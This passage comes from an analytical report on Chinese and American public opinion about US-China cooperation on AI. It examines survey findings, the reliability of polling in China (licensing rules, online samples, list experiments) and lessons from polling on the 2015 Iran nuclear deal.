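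1.96 × √(1.77 × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.28 × 0.72) ÷ 501) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 points. The 10-point rise is therefore probably real, while the 7-point rise in the share who saw a friend is only just outside the range of chance. The people who answered early may also have differed from those whom interviewers reached only after several calls. Still, the likeliest explanation is that good news about relations made people more willing to cooperate, at least for a few weeks.

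An experiment by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy supports this. The center surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025 and showed some of them news reports about US-China trade with a positive, neutral or negative tone. According to its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), people who saw no report rated the United States 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones. The difference between the positive and neutral reports is small enough to be chance, and the effects may not have lasted.

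The improvement in Chinese views of relations with the United States did not continue in late 2025. In China Pulse, a regular online survey run by the Carter Center and Emory University, the average rating of the United States fell from 37 out of 100 in July and August 2025 to 34 between late October and the end of the year. The share of respondents who called the United States a threat to China's national security rose from 61% to 73%, according to the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*. The two surveys had 1,428 and 2,506 respondents, so that increase is far too large to be due to chance. However, the summer survey was a pilot meant partly to improve the wording of the questions, so changes in wording could explain some of the rise.

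The Tsinghua center's favorability score for the United States rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025, whereas China Pulse recorded a decline. The difference may reflect timing, because the center compared one year with the next and finished its interviews in September, before the China Pulse decline. The two projects found fairly similar levels of favorability. If the center's scale runs from 1 to 5, a score of 2.38 equals about 35 out of 100 ((2.38 − 1) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.35). Americans rated China similarly, at 39, in July 2026.

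### A threat with shared interests

Many Chinese citizens who see the United States as a threat also think the two countries have interests in common. In the later China Pulse survey, 75% saw common interests in trade, 71% in global security, 68% in technological innovation, 53% in public health and 29% in education. Since 73% saw the United States as a threat, at least 41% must have held that view and also seen a common interest in technological innovation (73 + 68 − 100).

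The Carter Center notes that respondents saw the most common ground in the fields where the rivalry is fiercest, and less in those that diplomats usually consider safe. Tsinghua's respondents gave partly similar answers. They saw the most room for cooperation in trade, followed by exchanges between people, international security and technological innovation, with climate change and public health further behind. *Sovereignty, Security and U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2024) similarly found an unfavorable view of the United States alongside a belief that friendly relations mattered for China's economic development.

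These answers are encouraging for supporters of AI talks, but "technological innovation" covers far more than AI safety. A respondent may have been thinking of electric cars, or of China's interest in buying the advanced chips that Washington won't sell it. People who see a common interest also may not want to act on it. The published results of these surveys include no question about working with the United States on AI, so we can't tell from them which forms of cooperation, if any, people would accept.

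The Tsinghua center did ask how great a threat AI posed to China. Respondents rated 17 dangers from 1, for a very low threat, to 5, for a very high one. The table shows six of them. (The percentages in the center's own table add up to about 103% in every row, apparently because it divided by 1,949 people instead of 2,000. The figures here correct for that.)

| Threat to China | Average score | High or very high (%) | Low or very low (%) |
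|---|---|---|---|
| US-China strategic competition | 3.60 | 58 | 13 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 | 43 | 23 |
| Situation in the Taiwan Strait | 3.23 | 42 | 25 |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 | 34 | 28 |
| Uncontrolled general or super AI | 2.86 | 29 | 37 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 | 24 | 44 |

Uncontrolled AI ranked 13th of the 17 dangers, though ahead of nuclear war and terrorism. The use of AI with weapons of mass destruction ranked seventh, which suggests that people take a specific danger more seriously than a general one. Both scored well below "technological blockade", which presumably made people think of American chip controls. More Chinese citizens seem to worry about having too little access to advanced technology than about it getting out of control.

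That could make it hard to win public support in China for a limit on AI training. In the same survey, 79% thought the United States aimed to contain China's development and rise, and only 15% thought it hoped to cooperate for common prosperity. People who hold the first view might see an American proposal to cap computing power as another attempt at containment. A warning channel or a rule about AI in nuclear weapons would be harder to see that way, because neither would slow China's economy.

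### What do elite students think?

In *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) asked students at China's two most prestigious universities about cooperating with the United States on AI. They surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University from April 18 to 20, 2024. They recruited through each university's "Treehole," an online platform open only to current students, and paid each participant a random amount between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80). About 60% of respondents were men, which matched Corvino and Li's estimate of the share of men at the two universities, so they did not weight the results.

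Many of these volunteers will probably go on to influential jobs, so their views are worth knowing, but those views are a poor guide to what farmers or factory workers think. The table shows the main results as percentages.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral or uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80 | 12 | 7 |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85 | 9 | 6 |
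| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50 | 18 | 33 |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35 | 21 | 43 |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26 | 14 | 61 |

At least 65% of the students were both optimistic about AI and in favor of regulating it (80 + 85 − 100), so most of the optimists wanted government regulation. However, agreement bias may have inflated support for regulation.

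The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction, and AI that escapes human goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. When they ranked the risks of AI, surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices (27%), followed by existential risk, misinformation, wealth inequality, political tension and bias. Counting lower choices as well puts misinformation ahead of existential risk. The two rankings are compatible, because a student can consider extinction one of AI's most serious dangers and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause it.

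Students who worry mainly about privacy may see little benefit in the kinds of AI agreement that China and the United States are now discussing. The two governments have not made surveillance central to their talks, and an agreement on bioweapons or military AI would not restrict surveillance cameras in Chinese cities.

Corvino and Li took some of their questions from American surveys. In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their lives. When Corvino and Li put the same question to Chinese students, only 49% said the same. Rethink Priorities' respondents also ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction. The Chinese students were not clearly less worried than Americans had been a year earlier, even though they expected more good from AI. But students differ from the general public in both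 countries, and American opinion of AI has since become much worse.

### Thinking cooperation necessary and supporting it

The strongest evidence that any Chinese group sees a need for cooperation is that 61% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without US-China cooperation. Corvino and Li interpret this answer as a belief that cooperation is necessary. Students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed, but there were probably few of them, given how many expected AI to do more good than harm. Agreement bias would have made students more likely to agree with the statement, so the true share who thought cooperation necessary may be higher than 61%.

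Even so, the question asked for a prediction rather than a preference, and someone can believe that cooperation is necessary without being willing to give anything up for it. The 61% could include a student who thinks that AI will be unsafe without American cooperation and concludes that Washington should lift its chip controls and share its safety research, while China carries on as before. It could also include a student who considers cooperation necessary but impossible, and wants China to build the most powerful systems before the United States does.

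Supporting a worldwide pause comes closer to accepting a concession, because China would have to stop as well. Only 35% of the students supported it, so at least 26% (61 − 35) thought cooperation necessary but did not support the pause. Some of them may have preferred other kinds of cooperation or thought six months too short to achieve anything. Others may have noticed that a pause in April 2024 would have stopped Chinese companies from catching up with American ones.

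In China, as in the United States, support for AI safety looks much larger when the question doesn't involve stopping development. Corvino and Li report that in a Chinese survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organization, 91% of respondents wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Only 27% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and 6% supported a six-month pause in all research on large models. If respondents could choose only one answer, a third supported some kind of pause.

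American support for a pause seemed higher at the time, with 58% to 61% in favor in a 2023 YouGov poll and 51% in the Rethink Priorities survey. But those polls took place soon after well-known technology leaders called for a pause, and Rethink Priorities told respondents about their letter. Both polls also covered all adults, so the gap does not show that the Chinese public was less willing to support a pause.

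Corvino and Li also compare the students' views on cooperation with a November 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 59% of Americans supported an agreement between the United States and China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% opposed it. The percentages are similar, but the Americans were judging a specific agreement, while the students were predicting whether AI would be safe without any cooperation. The drone poll is better evidence of support for a deal, although it covers only one type of weapon. Chinese students might also favor such a ban, but Corvino and Li did not ask them.

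The students also answered before the first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, and before the three summits of 2026. Systems that carry out long tasks on their own have since replaced the chatbots that most students would have known. These changes could have made cooperation seem more urgent or a lead in AI more valuable.

### Compromise and international rules

The best evidence on whether Chinese citizens would accept concessions concerns the United Nations. In the 2025 telephone survey, 77% agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions about global problems within the UN, even if it sometimes had to accept policies that were not its first choice. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues) also reports that 48% wanted China to share world leadership, 41% wanted it to dominate and 11% wanted it to have no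 leading role.

The 77% probably exaggerates people's willingness to compromise with the United States. China can veto decisions of the UN Security Council, so a compromise there carries less risk than a treaty with Washington. The statement also offered no alternative. When Tsinghua University asked people in April 2024 to choose how China should resolve disagreements with other countries, 33% chose multilateral institutions and international law, 42% chose relying on China's own strength, and 25% chose relying on countries that support China.

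People with a college degree were more likely than others to want shared leadership, with 57% favoring it and 35% favoring dominance. This is another reason not to generalize from students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, who may be more open to cooperation than the general public.

Support for international rules in general is high in China. In the nine-country survey, Chinese respondents' average agreement that international rules and cooperation help secure peace was 5.81 out of 7, compared with 5.38 in the United States. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones. They may approve of international rules in general and still want their own government to decide about AI. Chinese respondents in Gallego and colleagues' experiment preferred UN leadership, so an AI agreement might be more popular in China under the UN's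 name than as a deal with the United States.

But many Chinese citizens seem to want to deal directly with the United States, provided it is on equal terms. A China Pulse researcher said that the Chinese public sees a world led by two powers and expects Washington to accept this, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026). The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that the public also expects equal treatment in trade.

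Equal treatment could mean different things in an AI agreement. Inspecting data centers in both countries would clearly treat the two equally. A cap on computing power could also apply equally to both, but a Chinese citizen who thinks the United States is ahead might see it as a way to keep China in second place, while one who thinks China is ahead might see it as a generous concession by China.

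## How far can surveys in China be trusted?

Surveys in China have the same weaknesses as American ones, such as unrepresentative volunteers and leading questions. They also have problems that hardly arise in the United States, because the Chinese state decides which foreign-backed surveys may go ahead, monitors what people say online and controls much of what they read. These problems don't all bias results in the same direction, and some matter less for questions about AI than for questions about the Communist Party.

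### Official approval and missing questions

Foreign researchers can legally survey the Chinese public only through a licensed organization in China, under the National Bureau of Statistics' *涉外调查管理办法* (Measures for the Administration of Foreign-Related Investigation, 2004). The rules also cover Chinese surveys with foreign funding or partners, and any survey whose results go abroad. Market research needs only the license, but a survey about society also needs approval for each project. Applicants must submit the questionnaire and can't change it later without permission. These rules are still in use, and the Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范* (2025) cites them as a basis for its own licensing rules.

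Such surveys may not risk harming national unity or sovereignty, leaking state secrets or undermining social stability. Because these restrictions describe outcomes instead of listing banned questions, researchers have to guess which questions are forbidden, and a firm that depends on its license has a reason to be cautious. Gallup, which announced in 2023 that it was closing its three offices in mainland China, had long struggled to poll there because of the rules, according to The News' *US consultancy Gallup withdraws from China*.

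Researchers have asked Chinese respondents about a worldwide AI pause, uncontrolled AI and weapons that attack without a human decision, so the subject of AI is not forbidden. But a question about letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers would touch on sovereignty and state secrets, and officials might well reject it. If there is little Chinese polling on verified limits, that may be partly because pollsters leave out questions they don't expect officials to approve.

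The rules may also affect how people answer. The first page of an approved questionnaire must prominently display the license number, the body that approved the project and a statement that taking part is voluntary. Seeing the name of a government office may make some respondents more guarded and reassure others that the survey is legal. Researchers can't lawfully test this by leaving the notice off half the questionnaires.

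### Who answers?

The best Chinese surveys used to send interviewers to randomly chosen homes. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly turned to online volunteers, according to *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* by the Princeton political scientist Truex (2025). These samples tend to be too urban, young and educated, and often include too many Communist Party members. Bots and people who rush through surveys for the reward are a growing problem. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting can't correct for groups that are missing altogether.

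Quotas correct only for the characteristics they cover. The Carter Center names age, gender and region among the quotas for its China Pulse survey, but not education or urban residence. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also controlled for urban or rural residence, but does not mention education.

Online samples probably make the Chinese public look a little too friendly toward the United States. In the Tsinghua survey, people under 45 gave foreign countries higher ratings than people over 60, and residents of the largest cities gave the highest ratings. But the effect may be small. In the later China Pulse survey, people earning at least 200,000 yuan a year (about $28,000) rated the United States at 40 out of 100, compared with 34 for everyone else. If such people made up 20% of a sample but only 5% of the population, the average would be about one point too high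 (0.15 × 6 = 0.9). As with American opt-in panels, biases that quotas don't correct could be more serious.

The 2025 survey by the Chicago Council and the Carter Center used random mobile numbers rather than a volunteer panel, but few of those numbers led to interviews. Smeltz and colleagues report 1,002 interviews from a sampling frame of 91,806 numbers, or about one for every 92. This is not a response rate, because interviewers may not have called every number, but with so low a ratio, the people who took part could differ considerably from those who did not. People willing to discuss foreign policy with a stranger on the phone may be unusually interested in it, or unusually confident that their opinions are acceptable.

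### How a list experiment works

Even a perfect sample is of limited use if people hide their views. Preference falsification means expressing a view one does not hold, in a survey or to an audience, because one's true view feels risky. People in China may sometimes do this for reasons other than fear of punishment. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has found that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the "standard" answer.

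A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to admit it. Suppose researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with, not which ones. The average is 2.1. The other group reads the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government," and the average is 2.8. Since the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.7 must come from the added statement, which implies that 70% of people agree with it. If 95% agree when asked directly, the 25-point gap is an estimate of preference falsification.

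The method protects people only if the number of statements they agree with doesn't reveal their view of the government. Someone who agrees with none of the five statements reveals that they do not trust it. Researchers therefore include at least one harmless statement that nearly everyone accepts. They also include one that nearly everyone rejects, because agreeing with all five would reveal that a person does trust the government.

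Face-to-face interviews can also weaken the protection, because a respondent who counts on their fingers may show the interviewer which statements they accept.

### How large is the gap?

Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online Chinese survey, based on common questions about support for the government. Direct questions produced 16 to 22 points more support than the list experiments. Truex gives a range of 24.5 to 26.5 points for a later version of the study. If both versions used the same responses, as seems likely, the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers analyze the data.

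*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) tested whether the gap varies by topic. It surveyed 1,602 people online from April to June 2018, soon after China removed the term limit on its presidency. To measure trust, respondents were asked how many groups they trusted from a list of neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. For some respondents, the list also included either the central or the local government. Another list measured support for removing the term limit.

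Nicholson and Huang also summarize earlier work by Wenfang Tang, who put a list experiment in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13, and by Li, Shi and Zhu, who used an online sample. Carter, Carter and Schick conducted two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. Truex reports that about 95% of their respondents supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with 65% to 70% in the list experiments. The table combines these results with figures from Hickel's summary in *Support for government in China*. For two of the studies, the direct figure is the list result plus the gap.

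| Study | What people supported or trusted | Direct question (%) | List experiment (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Central government | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | National leaders | about 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg, later version | National government | about 91 | 66 | about 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Central government | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Local government | 72.3 | 67.0 | 5.3 |
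| Nicholson and Huang | Removing the term limit | 59.6 | 37.0 | 22.6 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Xi Jinping | about 95 | 65–70 | 25–30 |

All of these studies still find majority support for the national government or its leaders. Truex concludes that the Communist Party has broad support but not the near-unanimous support it often claims.

Self-censorship also varies by type of respondent. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, and Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust while people with low incomes did not. Since online panels attract young city dwellers, they may overstate how much the whole population falsifies its views. This could help explain why Tang found such a small gap in a national sample, although surveillance also increased between his survey and the later ones.

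### Do the lists exaggerate falsification?

Some researchers doubt that fear explains much of the support people express for the state. Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, measured feelings about the state indirectly, by testing whether they affected people's opinions of television. They found that participants felt positively toward the state, which would be odd if they claimed to trust it only out of caution. However, people can also learn to react favorably to any mention of the state, so this finding doesn't entirely rule out fear.

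Researchers can also look for self-censorship in refusals to answer. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021), which Truex wrote with Xiaoxiao Shen, found that people in many authoritarian countries skip questions about their government no more often than people in democracies do. This casts doubt on the idea that people in such countries widely hide their real views. But Truex describes China as an exception, where roughly 10% of citizens seem uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime. These citizens are more often older, rural, less educated or outside the Party, which makes them rather different from the people who exaggerate their trust when surveyed online. Some Chinese citizens may therefore avoid risky questions by saying "don't know," while others may give the approved answer.

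Lists can also be misleading. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) found that lists put support for Vladimir Putin 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls, but they warn against taking this gap at face value. In an earlier test, which PONARS Eurasia describes, researchers asked Russians about the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro. Sixty percent supported him when asked directly, and the list estimate was nine points lower. Russians had no reason to hide their opinion of Castro, so the list method must have lowered the figure, perhaps because people lose count or don't count carefully.

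If list experiments lower Chinese figures by as much as Russian ones, about 16 points of a 25-point gap would be real falsification, and Nicholson and Huang's 13.7 points for the central government would shrink to about 5. The Russian correction may not apply in China, but a Chinese list experiment without a harmless comparison of this kind probably overstates falsification.

Lists are also imprecise, because the four harmless statements add variation that has nothing to do with the sensitive one. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group and their counts have a standard deviation of about 1. The margin of error for the list estimate is then

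1.96 × √(1 ÷ 1,000 + 1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.088,

or about 9 points. By contrast, a direct question to all 2,000 people, with 95% agreeing, would have a margin of about 1 point. A measured gap of 25 points could therefore reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 16 to 34.

Nicholson and Huang's estimates are even less certain. Their list result for trust in local government was 67%, with a 95% range that extended below 50%, a margin of at least 17 points. The 5.3-point gap is far too small to distinguish from zero. Their claim that people exaggerate their trust in local government may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

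### Insincere answers and sincere ones

A list experiment can detect people who hide what they think, but not people whose sincere opinions would be different if they had access to other information. For example, someone who privately doubts that the United States wants to contain China, but agrees because that seems to be the expected answer, might respond differently in an anonymous list. Someone who believes it after years of reading state media would give the same answer.

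In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave people in China access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive information. But when the researchers also encouraged them to use the access for a time, they kept reading such material afterward, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes changed substantially and lastingly. Many of their earlier opinions were presumably sincere, but depended on what they had read.

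Views of the United States may be especially open to this influence, because few Chinese citizens can compare the news with personal experience. In the Tsinghua survey, 81% of respondents said they learned about other countries from news media and 70% from social media.

Negative news reports lowered ratings of the United States in the center's experiment. But people who had read no report were the least willing of all the groups to study, work or live there, with 57% unwilling, even though they rated the country higher than people who had read negative news did. Differences between the groups that had nothing to do with the reports may therefore have affected the ratings too.

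A sincere opinion formed under censorship is still a real opinion, and a survey that records it is accurate. But the survey does not show what people would think after an open debate about an AI agreement. American opinions also depend on the media, but Americans can easily find journalists and politicians who contradict the government.

### Is cooperation on AI a sensitive subject?

A Chinese citizen can support or oppose working with the United States on AI without criticizing the Party, so questions about it usually lack the obvious safe answer that questions about approval of the government have. The gap for Xi or the central government therefore can't simply be subtracted from a poll about AI. Nicholson and Huang's estimates ranged from about 5 to 23 points within a single survey, and all of their questions were about domestic politics.

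People in China seem to feel fairly free to disagree about relations with the United States. When China Pulse asked how Beijing should respond to American visa restrictions, 40% wanted to restrict Americans in China, 32% wanted no change and 28% wanted to encourage more Americans to come. If there was a "standard" answer, most respondents either didn't know it or ignored it. Even on Taiwan, a far more sensitive subject, 22% of respondents in a survey that Truex describes said de facto separation was acceptable.

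Respondents don't seem unusually reluctant to answer questions about AI risk. In the Tsinghua survey, about 4% were not sure how much uncontrolled AI threatened China, compared with about 2% to 6% for each of the other 16 dangers on the list. This is only weak evidence, because people paid to complete a survey may pick an answer at random rather than say they are unsure.

Official messages could still bias answers, probably in different directions for different forms of cooperation. Xi has publicly urged the two countries to deal with AI's risks together, so a respondent looking for the safe answer would now support talks. But Beijing has not endorsed a cap on computing power, and the idea could remind people of American chip controls, so a cautious respondent might oppose it to appear patriotic. Chinese polls could therefore overstate support for a warning channel and understate support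 for a cap.

The answer that feels safe to give can also change quickly. Most of the available Chinese surveys took place in 2024 and 2025, before the recent summits and partly during a trade war, when expressing hostility toward the United States may have seemed safer than it does now.

The AI findings most at risk of distortion come from questions that resemble asking whether people approve of the government. Jungherr and colleagues found very high trust in China's behavior abroad, but a low rating could look disloyal. Of the students Corvino and Li surveyed, 85% supported government regulation, though some may have worried that disagreement would sound like distrust of the government. Even if 25 points of that support were insincere, 60% would still sincerely support regulation. Whether AI will do more good than harm is a safer question to answer, though years of favorable publicity may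 still have shaped the responses.

A list experiment about AI could replace some of this guesswork. The sensitive statement might be "China should agree with the United States to limit the most powerful AI systems." A separate group could read the same statement with Brazil in place of the United States, which would help show whether any gap came from the mention of the United States or from the method. Researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group, more than the entire China Pulse sample, to bring the margin of error down to 5 points.

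### What can social media add?

People choose their own topics and words on social media, so their posts can reveal views that a questionnaire missed, such as whether they associate an AI agreement with safety, national pride or access to chips. Posts also appear within hours of an event, whereas a survey may need weeks of preparation and official approval.

Social media posts are a poor way to measure how many people hold an opinion. Most people never post about AI diplomacy, state media accounts join the discussion, and censors remove some of what others write. Suppose 60 posts favor an AI agreement and 40 oppose it. If censors delete half of the opposing posts, a researcher who collects the rest will find 75% in favor (60 ÷ 80). Deleting half of the favorable posts instead would lower the figure to 43% (30 ÷ 70). Users who expect deletion or punishment may also write nothing, so even an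 archive that includes deleted posts would miss their opinions.

A public post can be riskier than a survey answer, because it may carry the writer's name and stay online for years. Social media posts are therefore no more likely than anonymous survey answers to show what people privately think.

Deleted posts can help show which views are sensitive, though. Researchers who save posts as soon as they appear can check later which ones have disappeared. If censors removed criticism of an AI agreement much more often than praise for it, opposing the agreement would probably be sensitive, and pollsters would have reason to distrust high reported support. If criticism and praise survived equally often, pollsters could be more confident in answers to direct questions about the agreement.

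## Does majority support make an agreement politically feasible?

Majority support in a poll is far from enough to produce a lasting agreement. Public support helps an agreement only if people have a real view of it, keep that view when opponents campaign against it, and care enough for it to affect how some of them vote. Officials also have to know what the public thinks, and those with the power to decide have to respond. Each of these conditions often fails, though leaders sometimes follow the public. Agreements can also get through Congress without majority support, as at least one major agreement did when only about a fifth of Americans approved of it.

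### Do people have an opinion to report?

Many people will answer a poll question about something they have never considered. Converse's 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side both times, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance.

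A simple model shows how bad this could be. Suppose a share *s* of the public has a firm opinion and always gives the same answer, while everyone else tosses a coin. Half of the coin-tossers will match their earlier answer by luck, so

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2 = 0.65, which gives s = 0.30.

On this model, only 30% of people had an opinion. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* examines the same series of interviews and rejects that kind of conclusion, because people's answers can vary even when they have a real attitude. Someone who leans slightly toward foreign aid may say yes one year and no the next without answering at random. If many people are like this, well over 30% have some real leaning, though a slight leaning is still easy to change.

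Converse also found that answers were less stable on subjects further from people's daily lives, and most of the less stable questions concerned foreign policy. A cap on computing power, checked by inspectors, is far from most people's daily lives, so if a poll found 60% support for one, much of that support would probably be a reaction to the pollster's description. Americans' belief that AI needs rules is likely to be more stable, since many pollsters have found it with quite different questions.

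### Would anyone vote on it?

Even a firm opinion may have no political effect if its salience is low, meaning that people care more about other issues. Foreign policy can matter a great deal to voters, however. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2019) reports experiments in which citizens of Israel and the United States evaluated parties or candidates whose characteristics varied at random. In both countries, security policy affected people's choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience.

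However, everyone in the experiment received the candidates' positions on security, so the results show how voters respond to this information but not how often they have it. In a real campaign, few voters would know where their senator stood on an AI agreement unless an opponent spent money telling them.

A small group of voters who care strongly about an issue can also outweigh a larger group who care less. In a hypothetical example, 60% of a senator's constituents favor a limit on AI, but only 2% of these supporters would change their vote over it. Another 25% oppose it, and 10% of these opponents would change their vote. Voting for the limit would then win the senator 1.2% of the electorate (0.60 × 0.02) and lose 2.5% (0.25 × 0.10). Politicians know this problem well. Zaller lists such committed groups, known as "issue publics", among the kinds of opinion that his theory of elite cues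 had left out.

### Do officials know what the public wants?

Politicians can badly misjudge their voters' opinions. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) compared American state legislators' and candidates' estimates of opinion in their districts in 2012 and 2014 with estimates from surveys. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, by over 20 points on issues such as gun control. Much of the error came from Republicans. Politicians could tell a conservative district from a liberal one, but their estimates were too far to the right in both.

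Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians generalize from the people who contact them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. If AI companies and opponents of China contact Congress more than other people do, legislators may likewise misjudge public opinion on an AI agreement.

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared the public's answers to 24 questions between 2004 and 2024 with foreign policy professionals' estimates of those answers. The professionals, who included officials and people in Congress, consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. On average, 78% of them underestimated support for policies such as joining the International Criminal Court, and 93% overestimated support for policies such as reducing the American commitment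 to NATO.

Across the 24 questions, the correlation between actual and perceived support was only 0.06. With so few questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 0.45, and the estimate is even less certain because several questions were repeated from earlier years. The consistent direction of the errors is much stronger evidence.

None of the questions was about AI, and officials may well think of voters as hostile to China rather than isolationist. Either stereotype would make an AI agreement look riskier to a politician than it is. Polls could help here, since Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which one poll of constituents, or a few dozen telephone calls, changed how legislators voted.

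### Do leaders respond?

The best-known argument that the public has little influence on US foreign policy comes from the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page. *Who Influences US Foreign Policy?* (2005) used about three decades of surveys to compare the preferences of government officials with those of business leaders, experts, labor leaders and the general public. Officials' views followed those of internationally minded business leaders most closely, and then those of experts. Labor had less influence, and the public had little or none in most of the tests.

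If this pattern holds for AI, technology companies' support would help an agreement more than a 20-point rise in public support. But Jacobs and Page measured what officials said they wanted, not what they did. Officials and business leaders may also agree because they read the same things and know the same people, without either group influencing the other. And business leaders don't always get what they want. Trump, for example, rejected the AI executives' call for a slowdown.

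Tomz and colleagues got the opposite result with a method that avoids part of this problem. They asked members of the Israeli parliament to consider a military crisis and randomly varied what each member read about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when they read that the public favored it, and they expected serious consequences for going against the public. Because the assignment was random, shared sources of information can't explain the difference.

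The two findings can be reconciled. The Israeli legislators knew exactly what the public wanted, on a subject Israeli voters care about intensely. The officials Jacobs and Page studied dealt with many issues that most Americans ignored. Leaders probably respond to public opinion when it is clear and voters are watching, and otherwise follow other people. An AI agreement could fall into either category, depending on how visible it became.

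### Polling on the Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal is a useful precedent for a verified limit on AI because it relied on inspectors to check a government that most Americans distrusted. Winning support for it was easier in one respect, since it put no limits on American companies.

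Two polls taken in the same week seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* asked whether people approved of the agreement without saying what was in it. *The Washington Post* and ABC News first told respondents that Iran would agree not to produce nuclear weapons, that international inspectors would monitor its facilities, and that sanctions would return if it cheated. In August, a poll reported in iMediaEthics' *Three of four Americans don’t know what Iran nuclear deal is* (2015) asked half its sample whether Congress should support the agreement, with no description but an explicit "unsure" option. Pew repeated its own question in September, in Pew Research Center's *Support for Iran Nuclear Agreement Falls* (2015). The results, in percent, were:

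| Dates (2015) | Question | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25–29 | Negotiating directly with Iran (Pew) | 49 | 40 | 11 |
| July 14–20 | The agreement, named only (Pew) | 33 | 45 | 22 |
| July 16–19 | The agreement, terms described (Post/ABC) | 56 | 37 | 7 |
| August 6–9 | The agreement, named only, "unsure" offered (iMediaEthics) | 17 | 24 | 58 |
| September 3–7 | The agreement, named only (Pew) | 21 | 49 | 30 |

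Support for the Iran deal was 23 points higher in July when the question described the terms. Undecided people making up their minds can explain at most part of that difference, because the share with no opinion was only 15 points lower. If all of those people had moved to support, it would have reached only 48%. Some people who would have disapproved of "the agreement" must have liked its terms. *Do Americans support the Iran deal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) estimated that perhaps one person in five was open to persuasion.

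The Post/ABC description covered the most attractive terms and left out that important limits would expire, so it would be wrong to treat the 56% as the public's true opinion and the 33% as a product of ignorance. A CBS News question did mention a time limit of "more than a decade." Any pollster who describes an AI agreement will also have to choose what to include, and opponents will describe it differently.

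The August poll suggests that most people barely had an opinion on the deal. Only 25% of those who heard no description of it knew that it was meant to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The pollster also asked people with an opinion whether they would be upset if Congress did the opposite of what they wanted. Counting only those who would be upset, 12% of the sample wanted Congress to support the deal and 21% wanted Congress to reject it. (iMediaEthics reports that more opponents than supporters would not have minded losing, but the totals in its article imply the reverse.) Opponents therefore outnumbered supporters and also felt more strongly.

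Polling on the Iran nuclear deal suggests that people can support an agreement with a rival they distrust. In the Post/ABC poll, 56% supported the deal and 64% were not confident that it would keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons, so at least 20% supported it despite that doubt. Pew's July survey looked at people who had heard of the deal and approved of it. Of those, 48% had little or no confidence that Iran's leaders would keep their word, but 75% had at least a fair amount of confidence in American and international monitoring. Trust in inspections may substitute for trust in a government, though people who already liked the deal may have been more willing to trust the inspectors.

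### Did support survive the campaign against it?

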